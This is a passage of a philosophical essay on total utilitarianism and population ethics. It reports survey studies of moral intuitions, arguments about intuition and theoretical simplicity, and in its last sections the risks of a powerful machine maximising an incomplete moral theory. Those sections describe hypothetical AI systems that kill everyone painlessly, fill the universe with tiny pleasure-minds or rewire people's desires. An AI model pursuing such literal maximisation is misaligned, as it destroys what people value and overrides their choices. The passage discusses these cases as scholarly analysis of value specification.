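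If the distant animals don't exist, creating the humans and the suffering animals makes the total negative, and Ghatanathoah thinks we shouldn't do it. If they do exist, the total stays positive, so his rule no longer forbids it, and the precedence of complex values seems to recommend it. The suffering we would create is the same in both cases. The problem is the same as with the ancient Egyptians, but the result is worse, because whether we may create animals in pain now depends on whether other animals exist in another galaxy.

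Ghatanathoah replied that he would never inflict great harm on existing animals to create a moderately happy human, because failing to create a creature isn't the same as harming it. He also came to think that he had confused two kinds of choice in his puzzle. He would rather create a person who will have a welfare of 100 than one who will have 95, but if the second person already existed, he wouldn't kill her to make room for the first. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the critic's objection if the animals in pain are new, as they are in the table.

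The critic had considered giving human welfare a larger weight instead, which would be separable. He disliked this because it would permit large harms to animals for small gains to humans, and because enough happy animals would still outweigh humanity. Giving humans absolute precedence avoids the second problem, but it implies that one barely happy human is better than any number of happy dolphins, which he found just as hard to believe. Another reader noticed that the three judgements resembled the priorities of a ruler who cares mainly about his fellow nobles, likes the peasants to be happy if that requires no sacrifice, and worries about them only when too many are miserable.

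### Harming animals for a greater good

Robert Nozick considered a different way to protect people, with the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we should maximise the happiness of all living beings, but there are strict limits on what we may do to a human. For example, a surgeon may not cut up a visitor to save five patients, but a vet may sacrifice one rabbit to save five. The view rules out killing people to make room for mice, but it could still require us to put insects first when we spend our time and money, since their happiness counts towards the total. *‘Utilitarianism for animals: deontology for people’* argues that anyone who takes people seriously should also permit them to do less than the best for animals.

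Philosophers have often assumed that Nozick's slogan captures what most people think. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues tested this in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2020, in print 2021), which reports ten studies with 4,662 participants. In the first study's scenario, a virus is about to kill a hundred individuals, and the only way to find a vaccine is to infect ten healthy ones, who will die. Each participant read about one species and rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). They also said how many individuals the sacrifice would have to save to be right, or that it would never be right.

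| Species | Average rating | Said it is never right |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% |

People were much more willing to sacrifice animals than to sacrifice humans. But if they were simply utilitarian about animals, they should have rated killing ten pigs to save a hundred close to 7, and a quarter said it would never be right, however many pigs it saved. Kahane and Caviola (2022) conclude in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* that most people accept a rule against harming a few to help many, that they apply it to every species, and that the rule is weaker for species they value less. In another study, participants were even slightly reluctant to destroy ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred.

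When participants could answer only "right" or "wrong", about 80 per cent thought it right to kill ten pigs to save a hundred pigs, and 51 per cent thought it right to kill ten humans to save a hundred humans. Only 4 per cent thought it right to kill ten humans to save a hundred pigs. On the first two questions, participants looked more utilitarian than they did on the rating scale, perhaps because those with mild doubts had to choose a side.

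The difference also appeared in how much money people gave. Researchers told 208 students in Oxford about a fictional plan for painful experiments on fifty human infants or fifty young pigs, which would help thousands of others of the same species. The students could give part of their £3 payment to a group opposing the plan, and on average they gave 52 pence to protect the infants and 21 pence to protect the pigs. In a separate study of 124 people, Caviola and colleagues used a statistical method to distinguish reluctance to harm the few from the wish to save the many, and found that only the reluctance was clearly weaker for animals.

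People also seem to object to different things when the victim is an animal rather than a human. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) found that participants thought it worse to torture an animal than to kill it, while for humans the difference shrank or reversed. This is close to Singer's old view that we can replace a merely conscious being but not a person. Participants judged animals and humans differently partly because they thought animals had less of a mind, but they also gave extra weight to human lives as such.

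Beliefs about animals' minds don't fully explain the preference for humans in the other studies either. Caviola and colleagues found that the preference persisted when they described the animals as more intelligent, or more capable of suffering, than some of the humans. A total utilitarian would have to call this remaining preference a prejudice. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, add that young children favour humans over animals less than adults do, which suggests that people partly learn the preference.

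## Whether intuitions or simplicity should decide between theories

Most objections to total utilitarianism end with a judgement about a case, such as that we should free Jones, that the surgeon shouldn't kill the visitor, or that Small is better than Large. These judgements are intuitions, meaning they seem right before we apply any theory. A utilitarian who disagrees with one can say that few people share it, or that most people share it but are mistaken. Surveys can test the first claim, but the second is harder to settle and depends on how much weight we should give intuitions and when we should follow a simple theory instead.

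### How people judge whole populations

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with Americans. It gives the total number of participants as 5,776, but the figures for the separate studies add up to 4,776 recruits, of whom 4,191 passed the checks.

In one study, 474 people imagined a world of a thousand people. Some always feel as if they are falling in love, and the rest always feel as if someone is torturing them. On average, participants thought that about 76 per cent had to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. If everyone had a mixture of both feelings, participants wanted them to be happy 75 per cent of the time. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so in another study 278 people were told that the good and bad feelings were mild and equally strong. The average then fell to 62 per cent of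 people, and the most common answer was 51 per cent, the answer a total utilitarian would give.

People don't seem to have reached these answers by adding up happiness and suffering. A further 356 participants used a scale from −100 to 100, on which 1 is very mild happiness. If the happy people are at 1 and the unhappy people are at −100, the total is positive only when more than 99 per cent are happy, but participants required 82 per cent. If the happy people are at 100 and the unhappy people are at −1, about 1 per cent is enough, but participants required 62 per cent. Giving extra weight to suffering can't explain both answers, because it would raise the first requirement even further above 99 per cent.

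In a study of 157 people, participants thought that creating happy people is good, contrary to Narveson's neutrality. They rated the effect of adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives are neutral, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding a person with a happiness level of 100 scored 5.1 on average and adding one at −100 scored 3.1, about equally far from the midpoint of 4. In *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, Spears (2019) had asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent of respondents thought that the prospects of a happy life and of a miserable one both mattered to the decision, and 15 per cent thought that only misery mattered. More reflective respondents were more likely to count a happy life as relevant. Chappell and McMahan deny that creating a happy person is as important as saving one, but neither study tested whether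 participants agree.

People cared about average happiness as well as the total. Participants preferred 4,000 people with a happiness level of 60 to 6,000 people at 40, although the totals are equal. In another study, 213 people compared a population of 1,000 at level 100 with five larger populations. They rated each comparison from 1 (the population of 1,000 is definitely better) to 7 (the larger population is definitely better). The researchers told some participants to answer quickly and others to think carefully.

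| Larger population | Its total, compared with the thousand's | Quick answers | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 times | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 times | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 times | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 times | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Reflection moved people towards the larger total in every row, but not far. The instructions also warned the reflective group against following their first reaction blindly, which may have hinted that it was wrong. Even after reflection, participants slightly preferred a thousand people at 100 to a billion at 50. Caviola and colleagues didn't test the Repugnant Conclusion, but people who resist a billion lives at 50 will probably also resist any number of lives at 3.

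Some participants preferred a world with more suffering people. In the last study, they compared a thousand people at a welfare level of −100 with the same thousand plus another thousand at −90. The average answer leaned slightly towards the larger population, whose average welfare is −95. The preference was stronger when the added people were at −10. But when asked directly, participants said it would be bad to add unhappy people who were less unhappy than the average. About 35 per cent of those who considered unhappy populations judged by average welfare in the comparisons and by total welfare in the direct question. They may have compared the two populations by imagining the life of a single inhabitant, as Harsanyi's observer does deliberately.

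### How much the surveys can support

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two experts evaluate this paper. One rated it highly and the other was moderately favourable (Bruers, Treich and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). In an online summary, Reinstein called it a strong start that needs further work.

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, noticed that participants seemed to contradict themselves by giving suffering extra weight when they judged whole worlds but not when they judged the addition of one person. He thinks the wording may explain this. The researchers asked what share of people must be happy for a world to be positive overall, but never what share must be unhappy for it to be negative. Someone might answer 75 per cent to both questions, regarding everything in between as roughly neutral, and so give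 happiness and suffering equal weight. Bruers also suspects that people's views about creating happy people depend on which other populations are available, especially once they see that the Repugnant Conclusion is at stake.

The anonymous reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) asked whether participants' answers were meaningful intuitions or "merely random behavior when forced into the utilitarian framework". Only 47 per cent of participants noticed that 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 at 40 have the same total. But random answers wouldn't have changed so regularly with the numbers, and participants who did the sums correctly showed the same preference for the higher average. The reviewer's objection to averaging participants' answers is harder to answer, because if some people care only about totals and others only about averages, the mean answer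 may not match anyone's view.

Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, avoided that problem by estimating each person's view separately. They gave 115 British adults 22 decisions about dividing a health budget between two groups. Health ran from 0, the worst a participant could imagine, to 100, the best. In twelve of the decisions, one group would exist only if the participant chose to create it. For each participant, the researchers then looked for the values of β, τ and inequality aversion that best matched the choices, using the formula

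V = N^β × (E − τ)

where N is the number of people and τ is a critical level. Someone who cares about totals has a β of 1, and someone who cares about averages has a β of 0. E is average health with a deduction for inequality. More exactly, it is the level that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it.

The researchers set aside 36 people whose choices the formula matched no better than chance. Of the other 79, 63.3 per cent had a β of 1, 21.5 per cent had a β of 0, and the rest were in between. All but one of the 79 (98.7 per cent) were averse to inequality.

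The "total" here is a total of E, not of health, so this is not a majority for total utilitarianism. For someone with the median aversion to inequality, one person at 40 and another at 60 are only about as good as two people at 41. More than half of the participants also had a critical level above zero. Only 39 per cent cared about totals and had no critical level, and at most one participant in that group was indifferent to inequality.

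Allanson and Robson also conclude that most people find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, because for 53 per cent of the 79 participants no number of extra people at a health level of 1 would be enough. But 1 is barely above the worst health a participant could imagine. Many people would think such a life worse than not existing, and a total utilitarian who agreed would also refuse to add people who had such lives.

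### Small benefits to many people

Surveys give stronger support to the intuition about Jones. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff analysed answers from 324 of the 383 people they recruited for three experiments. In one experiment, a hospital can treat either ten patients every three months for acute appendicitis, which would otherwise kill them, or a larger number for ganglion cysts, pea-sized bumps on the hand that hurt slightly once a month. Of the 77 participants, 94 per cent said that no number of cysts would outweigh the appendicitis. When the alternative was a benign growth that causes constant headaches, 68 per cent still said that no number would.

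Participants compared six pairs of illnesses. Only 3 per cent were willing in every pair to let the choice depend on how many people were affected, as a total utilitarian would be. Another 39 per cent refused in every pair. The remaining 58 per cent let the choice depend on numbers when the illnesses were closer in severity and refused when they were far apart, a view philosophers call partial aggregation.

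In the next experiment, Sally has one dose of antidote and can save either Ms Smith or Ms Jones from a lethal snakebite. If she saves Ms Jones, she can also cure Mr Jones's mild headache. A total utilitarian would save Ms Jones and cure the headache, since everything else is equal. But 55 per cent of participants wanted Sally to toss a coin. When Mr Jones instead faced a lifetime of weekly headaches, only 22 per cent wanted a coin toss, and 67 per cent wanted her to save Ms Jones and treat him.

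The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argues that a loss is too small to count against a life if the person facing it would have to accept it to save a stranger. Kneer and Viehoff tested whether people think this way. About 66 per cent of the 138 people in their last experiment said that no number of saved fingers could outweigh a life. Yet 41 per cent of this group thought they would not have to give up even one finger to save someone from a fire. Voorhoeve could still be right about ethics, but his view doesn't describe how these people reached their judgements.

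None of these participants had to consider the lottery argument that a tiny risk of torture is better for everyone than a certain speck in the eye. The questions were also about what someone should do, not which outcome is better. A participant could think that curing a billion cysts would produce more good and still say the hospital should treat the appendicitis. The experiments therefore show that most people reject the utilitarian's choice, but not which part of her theory they object to.

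### Reasons to distrust intuitions

Wide agreement shows that a judgement isn't peculiar to one philosopher, and in science too, an observation counts for little if nobody else can repeat it. But many people can make the same mistake. Psychologists have found that people tend to ignore how large a problem is, a bias called scope insensitivity that bears directly on population ethics. In a 1992 study, people were willing to pay about as much to help 2,000 birds as 20,000 or 200,000. Caviola and Greene note that saving a thousand lives doesn't feel a hundred times better than saving ten.

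Someone with this tendency will prefer Small to Large however many people we add to Large, because she notices the fall in welfare from 100 to 3 but hardly notices the rise in numbers. Armstrong meant his formula, which uses the logarithm of the population, as a way to value populations, but it could equally describe someone who can't grasp large numbers. We can't tell from the intuition alone whether it comes from her values or from the limits of her imagination.

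In one study by Caviola and colleagues, 789 participants rated their preference between two civilisations that differed only in size, on a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for the larger one.

| Choice | Happy people | Neutral people | Unhappy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

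Participants preferred ten thousand happy people to one thousand, but preferred one billion to ten billion. They had agreed to assume that there was no overpopulation, but some of their comments suggest that they worried about crowding anyway. The scores for neutral people fall in the same way, which suggests a general dislike of huge populations. If we subtract the neutral scores to allow roughly for this dislike, happiness raises the score by 0.47 in the smallest comparison and 0.23 in the largest, while unhappiness lowers it by 1.61 and 1.16. Both effects shrink as the populations grow, as we would expect if participants felt little difference between very large numbers.

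Huemer similarly argues that we should distrust our reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks we also neglect tiny amounts even when they add up, and tend to ask which world we would rather live in. That question leads us to favour the world with higher average wellbeing, whatever the size of its population.

These arguments work best against intuitions about enormous populations. We don't need to imagine large numbers to think that two people at 50 are better off overall than one at 95 and another at 6, or that a surgeon shouldn't kill one visitor to save five patients. Ross's example involves only two dying men. Scope insensitivity therefore gives us no reason to dismiss most of the cases in which total utilitarianism seems to leave something out.

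Caviola and Greene make a different argument about killing one person to save several. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to drop a large man from a footbridge into its path. In one study, 31 per cent approved of pushing him by hand and 59 per cent approved of opening a trapdoor under him with a switch. Hardly anyone thinks that touching him makes a moral difference, so people's reactions seem to depend partly on something irrelevant. But 41 per cent still didn't approve of using the trapdoor, so dislike of physical contact can't be the whole explanation. Caviola and Greene also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that contact is irrelevant, which is a judgement we have to make ourselves.

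### The principles rest on intuitions too

Utilitarians can't reject all intuitions, because their own arguments start from some. Sidgwick started from the apparent truth of impartiality, and Smart from a feeling of benevolence. The Pareto principle, separability and transitivity also appeal to us because they seem obviously right. If an evolutionary explanation of our love for our own children discredits that love as a moral guide, an evolutionary explanation of our sympathy for others should also cast doubt on the benevolence Smart starts from.

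Huemer trusts intuitions about abstract principles, such as transitivity, more than reactions to vivid cases. He thinks emotion, culture and self-interest affect them less. This is plausible, but intuitions about abstract principles have been wrong too. It once seemed obvious that a whole must have more members than any of its parts, because people had only thought about finite collections. Yet there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. A principle about welfare may likewise seem obvious because we have only thought about ordinary cases, and then we need a strange case to test it.

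The origin of an intuition can lower our confidence in it only if we have reason to think that origins of that kind lead to mistakes. Scope insensitivity meets this test well, because it also distorts judgements we can check by counting. The claim that all our intuitions about rights are remnants of evolution is much weaker, since it doesn't identify a comparable mistake.

### The argument from curve fitting

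Another argument for simple theories doesn't require us to know which intuitions are wrong. If intuitions are like measurements with random errors, a theory that agrees with all of them will reproduce their errors.

Suppose that saving someone from a certain illness is always worth 10, so saving x people is worth 10x. Mia doesn't know this, so she rates four rescues by how good they seem to her, and each rating is off by 2. We can fit her ratings with the closest straight line, y = 9.2x + 2, or with a cubic curve that passes through all four points, y = 30 − 35⅓x + 20x² − 2⅔x³.

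| People saved | True value | Mia's rating | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 11.2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 20.4 | 18 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 29.6 | 32 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 | 38.8 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | none | 48 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | none | 57.2 | −38 |

The cubic exactly fits all of Mia's ratings, while the line exactly fits none of them. But the cubic implies that saving five people is worth less than saving three, and that saving six is worse than saving nobody. It bends to match the errors in her ratings, which makes it less accurate the further we go from the cases she rated.

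Mia could discover this without knowing the true values. She can hide her rating for four people and fit only the other three ratings. A straight line predicts about 41 for the hidden rating, and a quadratic curve through all three points predicts 54. Her rating was 38, so the line's prediction is much closer. Statisticians use this kind of test to decide how complicated a formula to fit to their data.

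A philosopher who adds a new clause for every awkward case risks overfitting, like the cubic drawn through Mia's points. Ross's duties have no fixed weights, so they can fit almost any set of judgements. The total view has no adjustable numbers, while the critical-level view has one. Allanson and Robson already treat moral choices as noisy data, since their model assumes that people make mistakes in acting on their own values.

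But the argument doesn't favour the simplest possible theory. A horizontal line at 25 is simpler than the sloping one, and it implies that saving six people is no better than saving one. The sloping line does better here because the true values lie on a straight line. If they lay on a curve, enough ratings would reveal it, and it would be a mistake to keep the straight line. Williams asked why anyone should expect the truth about ethics to be simple. Curve fitting doesn't answer his question, but it explains why we need more evidence to accept a complicated theory than a simple one.

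We have plenty of evidence about everyday cases, because people have judged broken promises and unfair treatment for thousands of years and agree about many of them. So the argument for simplicity gives us little reason to throw out Ross's duties, and more reason to be wary of a special clause supported only by a reaction to a trillion barely happy people.

### New data and shared errors

When Mia tests a formula, she compares it with a rating that she didn't use to choose it. In ethics, the nearest equivalent is a case that nobody had in mind when they designed the theory. The total view has faced such a test. Bentham was mostly interested in laws and punishments for people who exist, and his theory later turned out to favour enormous populations of barely happy people. Most people think this is the wrong answer, so the theory seems to have failed. A utilitarian can say that their judgement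 is an error, but she has no independent measurement to support her. Unlike a physicist, who can build a better instrument, she can usually only consult more intuitions.

Another possible source of new data is what later generations come to believe. Bentham argued in the 1780s, in work he didn't publish, that the law shouldn't punish homosexuality, and Mill argued for the equality of women long before most people agreed. Utilitarians can fairly count these as successes. But Edgeworth reached his eugenic conclusions from the same theory, and later agreement doesn't prove that a view is true. To use this evidence properly, we would need to compare all the predictions of utilitarianism with those of rival theories, including the forgotten ones.

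The curve-fitting argument also works only if errors are random. If each person's rating is off by about 2 in a random direction, the average of a hundred people's ratings will typically be off by only about 0.2. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. Suppose everyone is too insensitive to numbers and rates the rescue of one, two, three and four people at 10, 14, 17 and 20. The simple formula 10√x fits these ratings almost perfectly, but it is wrong for every number above one, and asking more people wouldn't correct it.

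This is a problem for utilitarians who rely on both curve fitting and scope insensitivity. If errors about small benefits are random, the fact that 94 per cent refused to let cysts outweigh appendicitis is strong evidence against adding up welfare. If the errors are systematic, the utilitarian can discount that majority, but choosing a simpler theory won't correct the bias. She has to show what the bias is and how much it affects people's judgments. The evidence on scope insensitivity partly shows this for large populations, but nobody has shown that scope insensitivity accounts for the whole reaction.

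### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers don't choose between theories by intuition or simplicity alone. They use a method that Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They start with considered judgements, the ones they make calmly, with the relevant facts and without anything to gain. They then look for principles that would explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to trust, and they continue until the principles and judgements fit together. In the wide version, they also consider rival theories and psychological findings about moral judgements.

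Consider the argument about Small, Mixed, Equal and Large. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident of each of these claims:

- Small is better than Large.
- Mixed is better than Small.
- Equal is at least as good as Mixed.
- Large is better than Equal.

If "better than" is transitive, at most three of the claims can be true, so her confidence in the four should total no more than 300 per cent, but it totals 360. If she lowers all four equally, each drops to 75 per cent. If she thinks the evidence about large numbers undermines only the claim about Small and Large, she can lower her confidence in that claim to 30 per cent and keep the rest at 90. But that evidence is less relevant here than in Parfit's original case, because Large has only 100,000 people, about as many as a big stadium holds. Someone who shares Armstrong's worry about the last opera could instead lower her confidence that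 Equal is at least as good as Mixed.

Singer has objected since the 1970s that our considered judgements may come from abandoned religions or from customs that once helped our ancestors survive, so a theory that fits them might only organise our prejudices. Wide reflective equilibrium partly answers this objection, because learning where a judgement came from can be a reason to drop it. Kneer and Viehoff worry that philosophers may come to find their own theories' implications intuitive. Surveys of the public can test for this. In the case of appendicitis and cysts, the public agrees with the philosophers who reject full aggregation, so the intuition isn't just a product of those philosophers' theories.

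Two careful people can still reach different conclusions, as Huemer and Parfit did about the steps from Small to Large. Measuring how well each theory fits our intuitions won't settle the dispute, because they disagree about how much weight to give the judgement that Small is better.

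## What happens when an incomplete theory is maximised

Most moral theories agree about ordinary choices, partly because philosophers built them to fit the same familiar judgements. Huemer and Parfit disagreed about the steps from Small to Large, but they would hardly have disagreed about whether to stop a famine. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. Mia's straight line and cubic curve were similarly close for rescuing four people and far apart for six. Such differences matter little to someone who only makes ordinary choices, but they matter a great deal if some person or machine has the power to follow one theory far beyond them.

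### Two goods and one budget

Suppose a society has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and knowledge, and each unit produces one unit of either good. The value of the result is the amount of pleasure multiplied by the amount of knowledge, but the society follows a theory that counts only pleasure.

| Pleasure | Knowledge | Theory's score | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
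| 30 | 70 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the society starts with 10 units of pleasure, following the theory works well for a long time, because every shift towards pleasure is an improvement until the two goods are equal. After that, every shift makes things worse while the theory's score keeps rising. The score is highest when there is no knowledge at all, since any unit devoted to knowledge could have gone to pleasure instead.

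*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more general result. Suppose goods compete for limited resources, and a machine's score always rises with the goods it counts. If the machine keeps raising its score until it settles on an outcome, every good missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. That level can be above zero. If a law protected 20 units of knowledge, the society in the example would stop at 80 units of pleasure and 20 of knowledge, with a value of 1,600.

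In real life, the goods a theory leaves out often help to produce the ones it includes. Yudkowsky gives the example of freedom in *Complexity of value*. A little more freedom usually makes people a little happier, so someone who cares only about happiness and has little power will often support it. With enough power, she could create a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and she would no longer need freedom to achieve her goal. Smart's defence of poetry, that it leads to further pleasures, would similarly fail if those pleasures could be produced without poetry.

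How much value we lose when a good disappears depends on how the goods combine. A society with 100 units to divide between pleasure and knowledge might move from an equal split to all pleasure. It would lose all the value if we multiply the two amounts, but less than a third if we add their square roots, since the total would then fall from about 14.1 to 10.

### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky's complexity of value thesis holds that what people care about cannot be compressed into a few simple rules. He starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He doubts that anyone could express this list in a page of computer code.

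He imagines asking a machine to produce worthwhile happiness. It suggests filling the universe with tiny programs that receive high rewards. When we object, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and when we object again, a person living in a simulation. We then have to explain that we want friendships to be real, and what makes a real friendship good. At each stage, we have to give the machine information that it couldn't have worked out from our earlier answers.

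Yudkowsky also argues mathematically that we should expect attempts to reduce our values to a short formula to fail, because hardly any 1,000-byte strings can be compressed to 990 bytes. This is weak evidence, because the comparison works only if our values are like a string chosen at random. A table of planetary positions also looks complicated, but it can be calculated from a few short laws. Yudkowsky grants that factual inquiry has a simple core, the preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, but he thinks ethics has none. A utilitarian will answer that the core of ethics is impartial concern for welfare. The long record of simple theories that most people reject is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the mathematics is.

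According to the fragility of value thesis, a future shaped by all human values but one could be worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky's best-known example, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), is boredom. A mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without caring whether it really did so. A third might make real discoveries but give no weight to consciousness, so that nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of our values could achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it.

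The boredom example directly challenges total utilitarianism. If one experience produces more welfare than any other use of the same resources, the total view favours repeating it as often as possible. But a hedonist can reply that nobody in this future is bored and that the last repetition is as wonderful as the first. If we already agree that variety matters for its own sake, the example shows how much value we could lose by maximising a theory that omits it, but it can't prove that a theory has left something out.

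### A genie that takes theories literally

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) apply this worry to whole moral theories. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever consistent set of moral principles you give it, throughout the universe and for ever. It is enormously powerful and follows its instructions exactly, without common sense. They think a machine far more capable than people could be similar in both respects.

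| Instruction | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasant experience |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground |
| Follow a set of rules | Break one when two conflict, and cause harm in cases that no rule covers |

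A machine built to maximise the satisfaction of people's desires would rewire those desires. Each person's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's, so changing them is easier than satisfying them. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that no moral theory so far would produce a universe we want if a machine maximised it.

Some of these results come from careless instructions rather than from the theories. A utilitarian who counts only the desires people already have would gain nothing by changing those desires, and one who includes friendship and knowledge in welfare wouldn't want everyone to lie on the ground. But total hedonism does favour the universe of tiny minds if nothing else produces as much pleasure. Tännsjö and other hedonists could accept that. Our horror at it is an intuition, but scope insensitivity doesn't explain it very well, since we don't need to picture large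 numbers to dislike the thought of one person lying contentedly on the ground for ever.

Muehlhauser and Helm still hope to give machines a goal, and they favour ideal preference theories, on which the good is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Designers would then describe how to find out what is good instead of trying to write it down.

### How far fragility reaches

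Carlsmith sets out the best general argument he knows for fragility. Two rankings of outcomes can agree fairly well about familiar options but may have nothing to do with each other across the far larger set that a powerful machine searches. The top option in the wrong ranking is then like a random choice by the standard of the right one, and a random arrangement of matter is usually worthless. Carlsmith notes that the argument is incomplete because it doesn't explain when or why the rankings stop agreeing.

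He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific kinds of difference. A mind that gives no weight to consciousness has dropped a whole value, which is different from weighting values slightly wrongly. In the example of pleasure and knowledge, suppose the society counts both goods but gives pleasure a little too much weight, by maximising pleasure^0.6 × knowledge^0.4. It then chooses 60 units of pleasure and 40 of knowledge, with a value of 2,400, which is 96 per cent of the best possible value.

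If any small difference in values made a maximised future almost worthless, people would have as much to fear from each other as from machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which is worth almost nothing by Yudkowsky's standard. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. Someone whose values changed a little after reading a book would have to distrust her earlier self. Carlsmith doesn't accept these conclusions, and he thinks many people would create a much better future than a machine that maximised paperclips. People's values might converge if they reflected for long enough, but he points out that nobody has shown this. Alternatively, value may survive small differences better than the fragility thesis suggests.

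### Which views make the target narrow

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) asks how many of the futures open to us come close to the best one. In an essay with Fin Moorhouse, he gives extinction a value of 0 and the best future we could feasibly reach a value of 1, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as an even chance of either. They conclude that on most plausible views very few futures are worth more than 0.5, unless people deliberately aim for what is best.

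One of their reasons is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each with an independent score that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected average score is 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03, and about one future in 1,300 has a product above 0.5. Because the scores are multiplied, a society that does well on four factors can still lose nearly all the value by scoring close to zero on the fifth.

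These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to get freedom right may also be more likely to treat its minorities and animals well. If all five factors always had the same score, about one future in eight would have a product above 0.5. Real societies probably fall between full independence and identical scores, so the model supports the idea of a narrow target but doesn't establish how narrow it is.

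The total view also makes the target narrow because it puts no limit on how valuable a future can be. We might be able to affect about 20 billion galaxies. If no one else used the others, a wonderful civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation that spread to all of them might fall far short of the best future if it used its resources in typical ways, because the best uses are probably much better.

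By the total utilitarian's standard, then, most other people's ideal futures would be worth almost nothing compared with the best one, though they could still be wonderful. Yudkowsky's claim is stronger, because he thinks a future that had lost one of our values might contain nothing we would value. Even so, MacAskill's comparison has the surprising consequence that the total view ranks a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction above the certainty of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace in our solar system.

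A ceiling on value would avoid this but have the drawback that Cowen's dilemma predicts, and it often makes the target narrow in a different way. Suppose that good lives around g stars are worth g/(g + 1), and bad lives around b stars subtract b/(b + 1). A happy society around one star is then worth ½. Suppose also that a civilisation fills 10²² stars with good lives, except for one star where life is terrible. The good lives are worth almost 1, but the single bad star subtracts ½, or about half of that value.

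We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, which brings the civilisation's value back to almost 1. But then a future with a million galaxies of good lives and a million of equally bad ones is worth 0, the same as extinction, and adding one happy society around one more star raises it to ½. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible, though they found no other kind of view on which near-best futures are easy to reach. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe rather than to what humanity adds, our share is so small that the curve is practically a straight line, and the problem of 20 billion galaxies returns.

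A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but engineers build aircraft all the time because they are trying to.

### Learning values from examples

Yudkowsky's complexity thesis is about a machine whose makers have to write down its goals in advance, without letting it learn more from people. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, then on examples of good answers and on written principles, which they often call a constitution. A model trained this way can explain why most people wouldn't want to lie on the ground for ever, so it has the common sense the genie lacked.

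In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well values learned in this way carry over to new cases. They wrote four constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty, virtue and obedience to humans. A large model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained a small model on the results. Some versions learned from 500 examples covering many kinds of harm, and others from 500 examples about only harassment or only illegal acts.

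Before this training, more than 90 per cent of the small model's answers were unsafe. Even the least successful narrow version reduced harmful answers by about 56 percentage points on tests that covered many other kinds of harm. The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics and authority. After training with the consequentialist constitution, models agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, although their moral training had consisted only of answers to harmful requests.

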